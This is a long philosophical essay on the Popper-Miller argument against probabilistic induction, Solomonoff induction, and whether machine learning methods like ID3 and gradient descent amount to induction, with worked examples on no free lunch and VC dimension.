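### Is that the part that goes beyond the evidence?

Nobody disputes the algebra, but most critics reject the claim that "$H$ or not-$E$" is the part of $H$ that goes beyond $E$. For example, if the throw is a six, it is above three. "Above three" follows from neither "even" nor "six or odd" alone. Yet it surely goes beyond "even", and the evidence raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

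Other statements also imply "six" when combined with "even". One is "five or six", which has a probability of 1/3 both before and after "even" is known. Popper and Miller's statement includes all three odd numbers, and each one it includes lowers the change in probability by 1/6.

Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* reviews these objections and Popper and Miller's 1987 reply. They accepted the critics' facts but said the critics had not found a case of support without deductive overlap. "Above three" and "even" both imply "above three or even", which rules out one and three. Observing an even number verifies this shared consequence, raising its probability from 2/3 to 1. The rest of "above three" is "above three or odd", whose probability falls from 5/6 to 2/3. Popper and Miller also challenged believers in induction to define excess content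 better.

This reply relies on Popper and Miller's very demanding standard, by which two statements are free of overlap only if they cannot both be false. "It rained today" and "it will rain tomorrow" overlap because both can be false, and both imply that it rains on at least one of the two days. Nearly every case in which anyone would want to learn about tomorrow from today involves overlap of this kind. If two statements do not overlap, each must be true wherever the other is false. Verifying one rules out the cases where it is false, in all of which the other is true, and so counts against the other. As Intellectual Mathematics points out, the theorem's main equation directly implies that support requires overlap in this sense, so the reply does not defend the claim about which part of $H$ goes beyond the evidence.

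A blog post, *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022), makes the point without using probability. If the support for a hypothesis is the sum of the support for a deducible part and the support for the rest, and the deducible part must get at least as much support as the whole, then by subtraction the support for the rest can never be positive. Anyone who accepts both requirements has ruled out inductive support before looking at any evidence.

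In *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988), the philosopher Ellery Eells compared two sets of credences to argue against the claim that the support for "$H$ or $E$" is purely deductive.

| Statement | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ | 0.5 → 0.6 (+0.1) | 0.7 → 0.6 (−0.1) |
| $H$ or $E$ | 0.7 → 1 (+0.3) | 0.9 → 1 (+0.1) |
| $H$ or not-$E$ | 0.8 → 0.6 (−0.2) | 0.8 → 0.6 (−0.2) |

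The logical relations and the loss in the bottom row are the same in both columns, but the evidence supports $H$ in one column and counts against it in the other. The difference comes entirely from the middle row, where the starting credences differ. Deduction explains why "$H$ or $E$" ends at 1, but not how far it rose, so Eells concluded that the size of the rise is inductive support. The argument shows that the middle row is not *purely* deductive, but it is less convincing as a reason to call the row inductive. By the same standard, someone who learns that a die shows a two, and so becomes certain that it shows an even number, has partly used induction.

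Some defenders have persisted. Miller complained in 2014 that other philosophers had identified excess content in the same way, with little protest until it threatened inductive logic. He also conceded the technical difficulty that some pairs of theories have no excess content in this sense. For example, standard set theory with the axiom of choice goes beyond set theory without it, but no theory can properly be called the difference. In the lecture *Independence (Probabilistic) and Independence (Logical)*, Miller (2018) proposed measuring how far $H$ follows from $E$ by $P(\lnot E\mid\lnot H)$ instead of $P(H\mid E)$. The proposed measure is zero whenever $H$ and $E$ share no content.

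Most philosophers of science who have written about the theorem reject its interpretation. Intellectual Mathematics quotes a 1994 paper in which Colin Howson and Allan Franklin said that critics had "almost uniformly rejected" the definition of excess content. Some statisticians still take the problem seriously. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the objections but finds good reason to doubt that probability solves the problem of induction. It replaces probability with a measure of "possibility", on which a claim that covers many cases is only as possible as its most possible case. On that measure, the evidence can make "$H$ or not-$E$" more possible under some conditions.

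Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, cites the theorem among the reasons why learning from observation cannot produce AGI, and takes it to mean that raising a hypothesis's probability does not create new explanatory content. That may be true, but Popper and Miller did not prove it, since their theorem concerns hypotheses someone has already stated and does not address where hypotheses come from. The theorem also makes no difference to how a gambler or a machine should bet on "six", since either needs only its probability, which both sides agree rose from 1/6 to 1/3.

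### Deutsch's refutation of Bayesianism

Deutsch's main objection doesn't depend on the theorem. His *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science* criticises the view that science aims to increase our credence in true theories. Let $T$ be the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun, so its negation is that fusion does *not* power the sun. Suppose science tries to maximise some quantity, and $T$ has an amount $q$ of it. If the quantity were a probability, the negation would have $1-q$, but it has none, because it explains nothing. Deutsch concludes that science must be maximising something else, which he identifies as explanatory power.

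He also argues that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet someone who knows both understands a great deal about the world. He adds that if we expect later theories to replace our best ones, we believe our best ones are false, yet our deepest knowledge of physics still consists of those false theories rather than their true negations.

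These points are effective against anyone who thinks science aims at high credence. Popper had already argued against that aim, because the more a theory says, the less likely it is to be true, so someone who wanted only high credences could stick to trivialities. But a Bayesian can use credence to estimate whether a theory is true and something else to judge whether it is worth having. A doctor wants a diagnosis that is both likely and informative, and doesn't expect one number to measure both. On this view, the negation's probability, $1-q$, is the combined probability of every rival account of the sun, and it doesn't matter that this collection of rivals explains nothing.

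But Deutsch's example does show a real difficulty. Calculating $P(E)$ requires knowing how likely the evidence would be if $T$ were false. With the coin this was easy, because the only alternative was a fair coin. Nineteenth-century physicists who thought the sun shone because it was slowly contracting could have assigned some probability to "something else", but they could not have said what observations to expect if that were true. In fundamental science, much of the calculation depends on theories nobody has thought of.

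The conjunction of quantum theory and relativity is harder to assess. A Bayesian could say that each is *approximately* true, a claim that is consistent and may be highly probable. Deutsch would ask what is approximately true about them apart from their predictions, and there is no agreed account of closeness to the truth. Critical rationalists also need such an account if they want to say that false theories contain knowledge, and Miller lists approximation to the truth among the problems they have not solved.

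Deutsch later developed an alternative, a method of testing theories that uses no credences, in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2016). But even if science can do without credences and its goal is explanation, evidence could still make claims more probable. His refutation therefore supports the third premise, about explanation, better than it supports the first.

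### Where the priors come from

A simpler argument of Popper's causes Bayesians more trouble than the theorem. Suppose two hypotheses both entail the evidence. Bayes's rule divides both priors by the same $P(E)$, so

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

When two theories predict the evidence equally well, the evidence leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Popper called this result "shattering". Martin and colleagues give the example of two hypotheses, one that all swans are white and the other that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are white. No number of white swans seen in Raleigh will change the odds between these two. *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) concludes from the same equation that induction by probability is impossible.

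That goes too far, as Goodman's emerald example shows. Suppose "all emeralds are green" has a prior of 1%, "all emeralds are grue" has a prior of 0.001%, and the rest goes to the hypothesis that each emerald is green or blue at random, with equal chances. The probability that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green is then about 50.5%. After twenty green emeralds it rises to about 99.9%, because the random hypothesis has become very improbable and "green" is still a thousand times more probable than "grue". So the observations greatly changed a prediction about an unobserved case. But if the priors for "green" and "grue" had been swapped, the same twenty emeralds would have made it 99.9% probable that the emerald in 2031 will be blue.

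Bayesian updating can therefore support conclusions about unobserved cases, but which conclusions it supports depends on priors that the observations did not supply. Norton argues in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* that this is unavoidable, because no calculus of induction is complete and anyone who applies one must bring in inductive assumptions from outside it. He thinks it is a mistake to treat the "problem of the priors" as a temporary nuisance.

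Popper argued in 1959 that any universal law has a prior probability of zero, and as *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) notes, no evidence can raise a prior of zero. The argument is persuasive if each case is independent of the others. If each swan independently has a 90% chance of being white, the chance that infinitely many swans are all white is zero. But treating the cases as independent assumes that no swan provides information about another, which is the point in dispute.

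### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to work for every problem. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, describes his method as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions, meaning all those that some computer program can calculate. Write the observations as a string $x$ of zeros and ones. Each hypothesis is a program $p$ that assigns a probability $p(x)$ to every such string. If the program is $\ell(p)$ bits long, its weight is $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and the probability of $x$ is the weighted sum

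$$M(x)=\sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)}\,p(x)$$

The predicted probability that the next digit is a one is $M$ of the string with a one added, divided by $M$ of the string so far. A program that is ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight. "Grue" will usually start with less weight than "green", because a program for it must also specify a date.

In the simplest case, every program predicts definite digits, and the learner predicts whichever digit has more weight behind it. Each time the learner is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong digit drop out, taking at least half of the remaining weight with them. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, that program never drops out, so the remaining weight never falls below $2^{-1000}$. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so it can halve at most 1,000 times, and the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however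 long the sequence is.

Solomonoff proved a similar bound for data that involve chance. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution and $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program that computes it. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the digits before position $t$. The left side adds up the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities over an endless sequence. For a 1,000-bit $\mu$, the total is at most about 347. The predictions must therefore come closer and closer to the true probabilities. The only condition is that *some* program computes the process that produces the data, and this takes the place of Hume's missing premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

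The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. This matters because a program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs it. The standard defence is that any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, changing machines alters the weights by a factor of at most $2^c$, which enough data will overcome. But $c$ has no upper limit. Someone could design a machine on which "grue" is a single short instruction and "green" takes a long program. Its user would predict blue emeralds for 2031. The bound would still hold, because the emeralds observed in 2031 would correct the mistake, but that would be too late for someone who has to make the prediction in 2029.

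Nobody can build a Solomonoff predictor either. Calculating $M$ exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually produce an output, and no program can determine that in every case. A different formula would not avoid the problem, because for any predictor that a computer can run, another program can generate a sequence in which each digit is the one to which the predictor gave the lower probability. Computable approximations to Solomonoff's predictor exist, but different approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. A defender who answers the uncomputability objection with approximations therefore cannot also rely on convergence to argue that the choice of machine doesn't matter.

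### Does it answer Popper?

The two camps argued about this on LessWrong under a post called *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*. Its writer had watched Deutsch say in a talk that theories do not have probabilities, and thought Deutsch had not grasped how many of his objections Solomonoff had answered. The writer agreed that "What was, will continue" is too vague to be a principle of induction, but thought Solomonoff had supplied most of what was missing. A critical rationalist friend had objected that the choice of programming language was arbitrary. The writer had given the standard answer about interpreters, but admitted having no argument for any reasonable limit on their size.

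Commenters also objected that Solomonoff's "theories" are not what people normally mean by the word. The scheme measures the complexity of programs and is not meant to describe what exists. The writer replied that nobody should use it to compute exact probabilities for theories, and that it is valuable because it makes the idea of a "simplest theory" precise. A commenter answered that, in that case, Deutsch's remark was basically correct. However, one participant said that critical rationalists have no good argument against the kind of induction that only predicts future observations from past ones, which simple organisms and algorithms already do.

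That participant seems to be right. Miller's complaint was that "induction" does not name any specific process. Once someone has chosen a machine, Solomonoff's scheme is an exactly defined process that goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. A critical rationalist can call it guessing and elimination, which is literally true when the programs make definite predictions, because the data then only remove programs and leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged. But the critical rationalist then has to accept that guessing and elimination can be entirely mechanical, and that it provably leads to accurate predictions if the data come from a computable source. The scheme does not justify the choice of machine, so Popper's claim that nobody can justify induction still stands. Deutsch's claim that updating cannot generate a new hypothesis is true of Solomonoff's scheme only because every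 computable hypothesis is already on the list, and no computer can work through the whole list.

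## Whether machine learning is a form of induction

The second premise of the Popperian argument is that machine learning derives its results from data, or tries to. The argument needs this premise to apply what Popper said about induction to machine learning. People who know Popper's work well disagree about whether the premise is true. The philosopher Donald Gillies thinks that learning programs perform induction and so prove Popper wrong. Miller thinks they only apply rules that somebody guessed. According to *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI*, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) imitates induction and therefore cannot lead to AGI. Bruce Nielson and Daniel Elton, who also admire Popper, think most learning programs work by trial and error, which is how Popper said all learning works.

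### A program that learns a rule from examples

Gillies was a graduate student in Popper's department at the London School of Economics in the 1960s. In *Popper and computer induction* (2001), he recalls a lecture in which Popper called induction a myth and said those who believe in it "do not know what they are talking about". Gillies agreed for many years, but he had changed his mind by the time of *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Method* (1996), mainly because of programs that learn to classify things from examples.

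One of these programs, Ross Quinlan's ID3, is simple enough to run by hand. Suppose each patient's record shows whether the patient has a cough, a fever and a rash, in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The program receives the records and diagnoses of five patients.

| Cough, fever, rash | Measles? |
|---|---|
| 000 | no |
| 001 | no |
| 010 | no |
| 011 | yes |
| 100 | no |

ID3 builds a tree of questions, starting with the one whose answer removes the most uncertainty about the diagnosis. With one "yes" among five cases, the uncertainty is about 0.72 bits. Asking about the cough removes only 0.07 bits. Asking about the fever removes 0.32, because everyone without a fever is a "no", and asking about the rash removes the same amount. Suppose the program breaks the tie by asking about fever. The rash then separates the two patients who have a fever, and the program stops because the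 tree fits all five cases. Starting with the rash would have led to the same rule. That rule is "measles if there is a fever and a rash", and it also covers three kinds of patient that were not in the data.

Nobody wrote that rule into the program. Gillies thinks such programs make Popper's outright denial of induction untenable. He has returned to the question since, most recently with Marco Gillies, who uses machine learning in virtual reality research. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy of Science from the 1990s to 2020* (2020) examines how far the newer methods change the conclusions he drew in 1996.

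### The guesses built into the program

Miller grants that learning machines are an impressive feat of engineering, but he considers them "devoid of methodological significance". In his view, a conclusion that goes beyond its premises is either a guess or the output of a procedure that somebody guessed would suit the task. In the measles example, Quinlan guessed that short trees with the most informative questions at the top would hold for new cases, and the program applies this guess mechanically.

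Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini (2005), in *Machine Learning from Examples*, work out a similar reply to Gillies in detail. They start from a textbook definition of a program's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Let $D$ be the training data, $x$ a new case and $L(x,D)$ the program's classification of that case. The bias is a minimal set of assumptions $B$ such that, for every new case,

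$$B \land D \land x \;\vdash\; L(x,D)$$

where $\vdash$ means "entails". If $B$ says that the correct rule is the one ID3's procedure finds, then $B$ and the five cases together entail that a patient with all three symptoms has measles. If that patient turns out not to have measles, either $B$ or the data must be wrong. On this account the program deduces its predictions from a conjecture, and a bad prediction refutes the conjecture or the data. ID3 does only the "trial" half of trial and error, though, because it cannot revise its own bias.

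The bias can be wrong. If an irrelevant fact, such as the patient's ward, happens to separate the training cases well, ID3 will put it near the top of the tree. Datteri and colleagues cite experiments with noisy data in which fitting such coincidences cut accuracy by 10 to 25% on most problems. More examples may not fix this, because they can introduce new coincidences.

Their other example is a robot that learns by reward. Its designers said that it learned to navigate "assuming no knowledge of the world". The robot has three behaviours (heading for the goal, avoiding obstacles and wandering at random) and adjusts the strength of each according to its recent progress. In one version, when it makes no headway among obstacles, it increases avoidance and wandering, which helps it get round large clusters. In a room full of evenly spaced obstacles, the same change would keep it out of every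 gap, so it would have to reduce avoidance to squeeze through. The designers had to choose between these responses, and the right choice depends on the robot's surroundings.

This analysis seems correct, but it helps Popper less than it appears to. Any inference can be made deductive by adding a premise that links its existing premises to its conclusion. "These swans are white, so all swans are white" becomes valid if we add that all swans are the same colour as these. The added premise states what the inference assumes, but the conclusion still depends on the observed swans, just as ID3's rule depends on the five patients.

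Hartmann (2004) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Methodological Implications* that the success of a tool rarely settles a philosophical dispute, which is a more general reason to distrust Gillies's approach. He was discussing Gillies's view that the development of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which variables depend on which, bears on arguments over the meaning of probability. Researchers like these networks because they are easy to use and give people plenty to work on, but Hartmann points out that neither fact shows that probability is the right way to represent uncertainty. Similarly, ID3's successes do not show that anyone can justify its bias. But Popper also claimed that induction never happens, and a working program could be a counterexample to that claim.

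### Failed induction, or successful trial and error

*The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* argues that training neural networks resembles "attempts to implement induction" rather than conjecture and criticism, since the networks are meant to generalise from patterns in data. It does not discuss bias. It accepts that deep learning is useful for some problems, but concludes that deep learning will never lead to AGI. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, likewise treats neural networks' trouble with unfamiliar data as a case of Hume's problem of induction.

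Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same philosophy. They say that "Baconian" induction, which derives universal laws from instances, does not exist, but that "statistical" induction, such as estimating the proportion of white swans from a random sample, does. They argue that most AI methods depend mainly on a third process, variation and selection. The psychologist Donald Campbell had proposed that all gains in knowledge come from this process, and Popper endorsed the idea. One of Campbell's examples was the paramecium, a single-celled organism that, when blocked, tries one direction after another until it finds a clear path.

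By this standard, a chess program that compares possible moves is using variation and selection. Nielson and Elton say that deep learning does this at two levels. Developers try different settings, such as the size of the training steps, and for each choice the program tries to find better weights until the loss stops falling. If this is right, *The Case* has misdescribed deep learning, and its argument fails because it relies on deep learning lacking conjecture and criticism.

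The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani, also a critical rationalist, objected in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson* that the scheme is so loose that every algorithm fits it. Nielson and Elton had offered the naive Bayes classifier as an exception, because it calculates probabilities by a fixed formula. Masrani replied that the classifier calculates a score for each possible answer and keeps the highest, which one could equally well describe as trying variants and selecting the best. He also pointed out that the paper defines "knowledge-creation" as the improvement of variants by this process, which makes it true by definition that most AI algorithms create knowledge.

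Elton accepted the criticisms and wrote that deep learning is at least inductive in the sense that it fits patterns in large amounts of data. Nielson replied that he had been looking for counterexamples to Campbell's theory rather than defending it, and that he thought the apparent conflict between Popper and machine learning was a matter of terminology.

Much of machine learning is a form of induction. But the Popperian argument about AGI cannot treat it as one, because the argument relies on the word "induction" to infer a limit on machines from Popper's logic.

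### The dilemma

If induction is impossible, trained systems must work some other way, and anti-inductivism alone does not limit what they can do. If they do perform induction, then induction is possible and the argument's first premise is false.

*The Case* argues that deep learning will fail because induction is impossible, but it also says that deep learning has succeeded in many areas. Those successes need an explanation. If the explanation is that training amounts to guessing and correcting, we would need a further reason to think that training will not produce general intelligence.

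A defender's best reply is that designers with a false theory of knowledge will build the wrong thing. Engineers who think that knowledge comes from data will collect more data and reward a closer fit to it. They will have no reason to build whatever lets people invent explanations and criticise them. Their systems may work quite well, for reasons the engineers misunderstand, and still lack that ability. This version of the argument requires only that the belief in induction has misled the people who make trained systems, not that the systems themselves perform induction.

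The reply is coherent, and bad theories do waste effort, as they did in alchemy. But people have also learned much about machines while holding false theories. In 1824, Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while thinking of heat as an indestructible fluid. Evolution produced human minds with no theory at all. A false theory makes it likely that something will be missing only if that thing has to be deliberately designed, and there is no argument in the reply that it does.

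It is also doubtful that engineers hold the theory Popper attacked, that observations can produce general knowledge on their own. Datteri and colleagues take their definition of inductive bias from Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning*, a standard 1997 textbook, and part of that definition is that data alone do not determine a prediction. Mitchell also assumes that a rule fitting enough training examples will fit unobserved ones, but he treats this as a hypothesis that may be false. Most critical rationalists could accept that description of learning if it avoided the word "inductive".

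So defenders of the reply have to say which ability the engineers have left out and show that training does not produce it. Deutsch says it is the ability to create explanations, but that claim is the argument's third premise and needs its own support.

### Popper's own induction machine

Popper was less hostile to learning machines than many of his followers. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, he pointed out that the builders of an induction machine must decide in advance which things the machine will treat as similar. He described such a machine in more detail in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, which he wrote largely in the 1950s and published in 1983. Masrani quotes the passage at length.

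The machine's world consists of balls that roll out of a pipe, one every second. Some are steel and others a different metal, and they come in several colours. The world's "laws" might be that steel balls always arrive in threes, or that 10 in every 100 steel balls are blue and 20 are green. The machine needs a magnetic needle to detect steel, another detector for colour, and counters. Its builders must also adjust it to the *kind* of law that its world obeys, such as laws of succession or stable frequencies, though not to the actual laws. It can then form hypotheses, test them and eliminate the false ones, and "may thus learn from experience".

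Popper says he never denied that people, like the machine, can use "the simple inductive rule" successfully if conditions are appropriate. He denies that we can find out *by induction* whether they are appropriate. If the machine succeeds, it does so because its builders made a world that suits it.

This is hard to reconcile with a passage that Gillies quotes from *Conjectures and Refutations*, in which Popper denied that induction occurs in the mind, in everyday life or in science. If people can use the simple inductive rule successfully in a suitable world, then induction sometimes happens, and Popper can defend only the weaker claim that nobody can justify it. Masrani is content with the weaker claim. He calls machine learning inductive and says it works because people choose datasets on which induction can work.

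Popper's ball machine had fixed detectors for steel and colour, but a modern image network forms its detectors, such as those for edges, fur and ears, during training. Its builders supply only the brightness of each pixel and a general layout for the calculation, so they no longer decide directly what counts as similar. Their choices still affect it, because a different layout or training procedure could produce different detectors from the same pictures.

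### No free lunch

The measles example shows how much depends on such choices. Three yes-or-no symptoms make eight kinds of patient, and the data included five. Each of the other three could be a yes or a no, so $2^3=8$ complete rules fit the data perfectly.

The table lists them and counts the mistakes two predictors would make under each. ID3 predicts measles only for the last unseen patient. The other predictor uses the rule "at least two of the three symptoms", which also fits the five known cases, and predicts measles for all three unseen patients.

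| True answers for 101, 110, 111 | ID3's mistakes | Rival's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 1 | 3 |
| no, no, yes | 0 | 2 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 2 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 3 | 1 |
| yes, yes, yes | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Any other predictor would do just as well. For each unseen patient, four of the eight rules give yes and four give no, so a prediction is wrong under exactly half of them, and three predictions produce $3\times\tfrac12=1.5$ mistakes on average. A program that tossed a coin would also average 1.5, as would one that predicted the opposite of ID3. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, known as the "no free lunch" theorems, in the 1990s. Under these theorems, all learning methods are equally good on cases they have not seen when averaged over every possible rule.

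The average gives equal weight to all eight rules, which amounts to assuming that a coin toss settles each unseen diagnosis. If that were so, data from five million patients would not help anyone diagnose the next kind. The theorem therefore does not prove that machines cannot learn from data, although Popperians could take it that way. It shows that a method can do better than chance only if it has a bias that suits the world it is in, which puts Popper's remark about appropriate conditions in a form that one can calculate.

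The result applies equally to people. If a doctor conjectures any of the eight rules and checks it against the five known patients, she will find no counterexamples, and her predictions will average 1.5 mistakes whichever rule she chooses. She may do much better in practice, because she knows about viruses and has reason to doubt that a cough matters. That knowledge is also a bias in the technical sense, since it makes her favour some of the eight rules over others that fit the five cases equally well. The theorems therefore count against learning without assumptions, by people or machines, and give no reason to prefer conjecture to training.

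### Refutability as a number

Learning theory also offers some guidance on how strong a bias has to be. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured the flexibility of a set of rules by the largest number of cases it could fit *whatever the answers were*, a number now called its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. Suppose a program must separate plus signs from minus signs on a sheet of paper with one straight line. Three points that do not lie in a row can be labelled in eight ways, and a line can separate the signs in all of them. Every arrangement of four points, however, has at least one labelling that no line can separate. In a square, for example, this happens when plus signs are at one pair of opposite corners and minus signs are at the other. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore 3.

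A program that fits three such points with a line has shown nothing, since it could not have failed. If it fits ten thousand, it could easily have failed, and the fit is evidence that the line will work on new points. Vapnik made this exact. Let $h$ be the VC dimension and $n$ the number of examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the set satisfies

$$\text{error on new cases}\;\le\;\text{error on the examples}+\sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2n}{h}+1\right)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}}$$

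For lines in a plane and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.45 with a hundred examples, which makes the bound nearly useless. With ten thousand examples it is about 0.06, so a line that misclassifies 2% of them will probably misclassify no more than about 8% of new cases. For a set of rules with a VC dimension of 1,000, the term would be 0.63 even with ten thousand examples.

This is much like Popper's view that a theory earns credit only by passing tests it could have failed. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares the VC dimension with a measure Popper proposed in 1934. Popper's dimension of a theory is the largest number $d$ such that no $d$ observations could refute the theory but some $d+1$ could. For the theory that a straight line separates the pluses from the minuses, this number is 2, because three points in a row labelled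 plus, minus, plus refute it. A theory has a VC dimension of at least $d$ if some set of $d$ points cannot refute it, however they are labelled, whereas Popper's dimension requires this of every set of $d$ points.

The gap between the two dimensions widens with more measurements. For the theory that a flat surface separates men from women by weight, height and waist, the VC dimension is 4 and Popper's is still 2. Corfield and colleagues give an example of three people who would refute this theory: a woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist, a man of 70 kg and 170 cm with a 90 cm waist, and a woman of 80 kg and 180 cm with a 100 cm waist. The man lies exactly halfway between the two women, so no flat surface can put him on one side and both of them on the other.

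They also find errors in Popper. He gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of 5, although three exact positions in a straight line would refute it. He thought a family of curves is easier to refute the fewer adjustable numbers it has, and he counted sine waves as simple. But a rule that labels a point "plus" wherever $\sin(bx)$ is positive has only one adjustable number, $b$, and an infinite VC dimension, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points that it can label in every possible way if the wave oscillates fast enough. Conversely, some methods with very many adjustable numbers have a low VC dimension.

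Corfield and colleagues also consider a more charitable reading, that Popper was interested in a different activity. Statistical learning usually takes whatever examples arrive, while Popper's scientist looks for observations that would refute a theory. *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, by Yevgeny Seldin and Bernhard Schölkopf (2013), finds that ideas from the theory of learners that choose which cases to ask about are closer to Popper's, though still only distantly related. Active science does differ from passive learning, but machines can do both. In an abstract for the workshop *Data Mining and Fishing Trips in the Empirical Sciences*, the chemist Douglas Kell describes a "Robot Scientist" of 2004 that carried out repeated cycles of active learning about gene function without human help.

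Corfield and colleagues suggest that Vapnik's theory could have given Popper a way to say how far we can trust the predictions of a well-tested theory. Salmon had complained that Popper lacked one. Popper might have found Vapnik's theory acceptable because it estimates how accurate a rule will be without assigning any probability to its being true. But its guarantee holds only if new cases come independently from the same source as the examples, an assumption that takes the place of Hume's missing premise. If the clinic starts seeing patients from a country with a different disease, the guarantee does not cover them.

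The VC measure also does not explain the success of deep learning. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image networks can learn to label tens of thousands of training pictures perfectly even when the labels are random. Because such a network could fit almost any labels, the VC measure gives no guarantee that a network that fits the correct ones will classify new pictures well. Yet the same networks do classify new pictures well when they are trained on correct labels. Some further bias in the network's layout, the training procedure, or both must explain this, and researchers only partly understand it. Anyone who derives the limits of trained networks from the theory of knowledge alone is therefore assuming they know the effects of a bias that nobody has fully described.

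### Whether gradient descent guesses

Whether deep learning is trial and error, as Nielson and Elton claim, depends on how one describes gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Suppose a model with a single weight, $y=wx$, is fitted to the three measurements used earlier, 2 at $x=1$, 4 at $x=2$ and 6 at $x=3$. If the loss is the average squared error, its gradient is $\tfrac{28}{3}(w-2)$. Starting from $w=0$ with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent gives successive values of $w$ of about 0.93, 1.43, 1.70 and 1.84, approaching 2.

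The starting value is a guess, and the data show that it is wrong. The program then calculates from the error which way to move the weight and how far, rather than making another guess and checking whether it is better. With a step size of 0.25, the first step would go to 4.67, which is further from 2 than the starting point was. The program would keep that value and go on to a worse one, because the basic procedure doesn't compare the new weight with the old one and reject the worse. A developer who notices that the loss is rising will choose a smaller step, which is certainly trial and error. So Nielson and Elton seem to be right about the outer loop, in which people or programs try out settings, but their description doesn't fit the inner loop, in which the program adjusts the weight.

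Hartmann makes a similar distinction between modifying and testing an estimate of a probability. Gillies had described such an estimate as a conjecture that new data may falsify. Hartmann replies that recalculating the estimate from the old and new data together modifies it without testing it. Gradient descent is closer to such modification than to refutation.

The difference matters because Miller holds that experience can only exclude hypotheses, whereas in gradient descent the error also gives a direction and a size for the correction. The advantage over blind guessing grows with the number of weights. In a network with a billion weights, a small step in a random direction typically changes the loss about 1/30,000 as much as a step of the same size along the gradient, and half of all random steps increase the loss.

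A critical rationalist can reply that the data alone give no direction, because the gradient also depends on the current weights, the form of the network and the choice of loss, all of which came first. That is true, and it preserves Popper's point that learning always starts from something. But it also means that once a learner has a starting point, experience can do more than eliminate its mistakes. A gradient calculated from examples is fairly close to the "instruction from without" that Popper said does not exist.

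Some evidence supports the selection view. Nielson and Elton cite work by Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues, who took large networks with random weights and got good performance by choosing which connections to keep, without changing any weights. The useful parts were therefore present before any learning, as in natural selection. However, the researchers used gradients to choose the connections, so the search was still guided. The reward stage of training a language model fits the selection view better, although it also uses gradients to change the weights.

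Nielson and Elton give a counterexample of their own that suggests the classification matters less than either side supposes. For a straight-line model, one can skip the search and calculate the best weight directly. With the three measurements above,

$$w=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}=\frac{2+8+18}{1+4+9}=\frac{28}{14}=2$$

There are no variants here to select from. Gradient descent approaches the same weight by small corrections, and a program that tried random weights and kept the best would also get there, but more slowly. All three methods would predict 8 at $x=4$, and none could find a curve, because the model contains only straight lines. This limit comes from the rules that the model can express, and it stays the same whether the method is called induction, deduction or trial and error.

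## The difference between predicting and explaining

Deutsch argues that engineers have left the ability to create explanations out of trained systems. In his view, these systems predict, and improving their predictions does not make them able to explain. Whether he is right depends on what an explanation is and on what happens inside a network that predicts well.

In his paper on experimental tests, Deutsch defines a scientific explanation as a statement of what is there in reality, how it behaves and how that accounts for the facts in question. Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of this kind, rather than of what people will observe. A sailor can use a tide table to predict when the water will be high, and the predictions can be extremely accurate even if the table contains nothing about the moon, which is largely what the explanation of the tides is about.

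Deutsch considers an explanation bad to the extent that it fails to account for the facts, conflicts with otherwise good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. A good explanation is therefore "hard to vary", meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for the facts.

### Persephone and the tilted Earth

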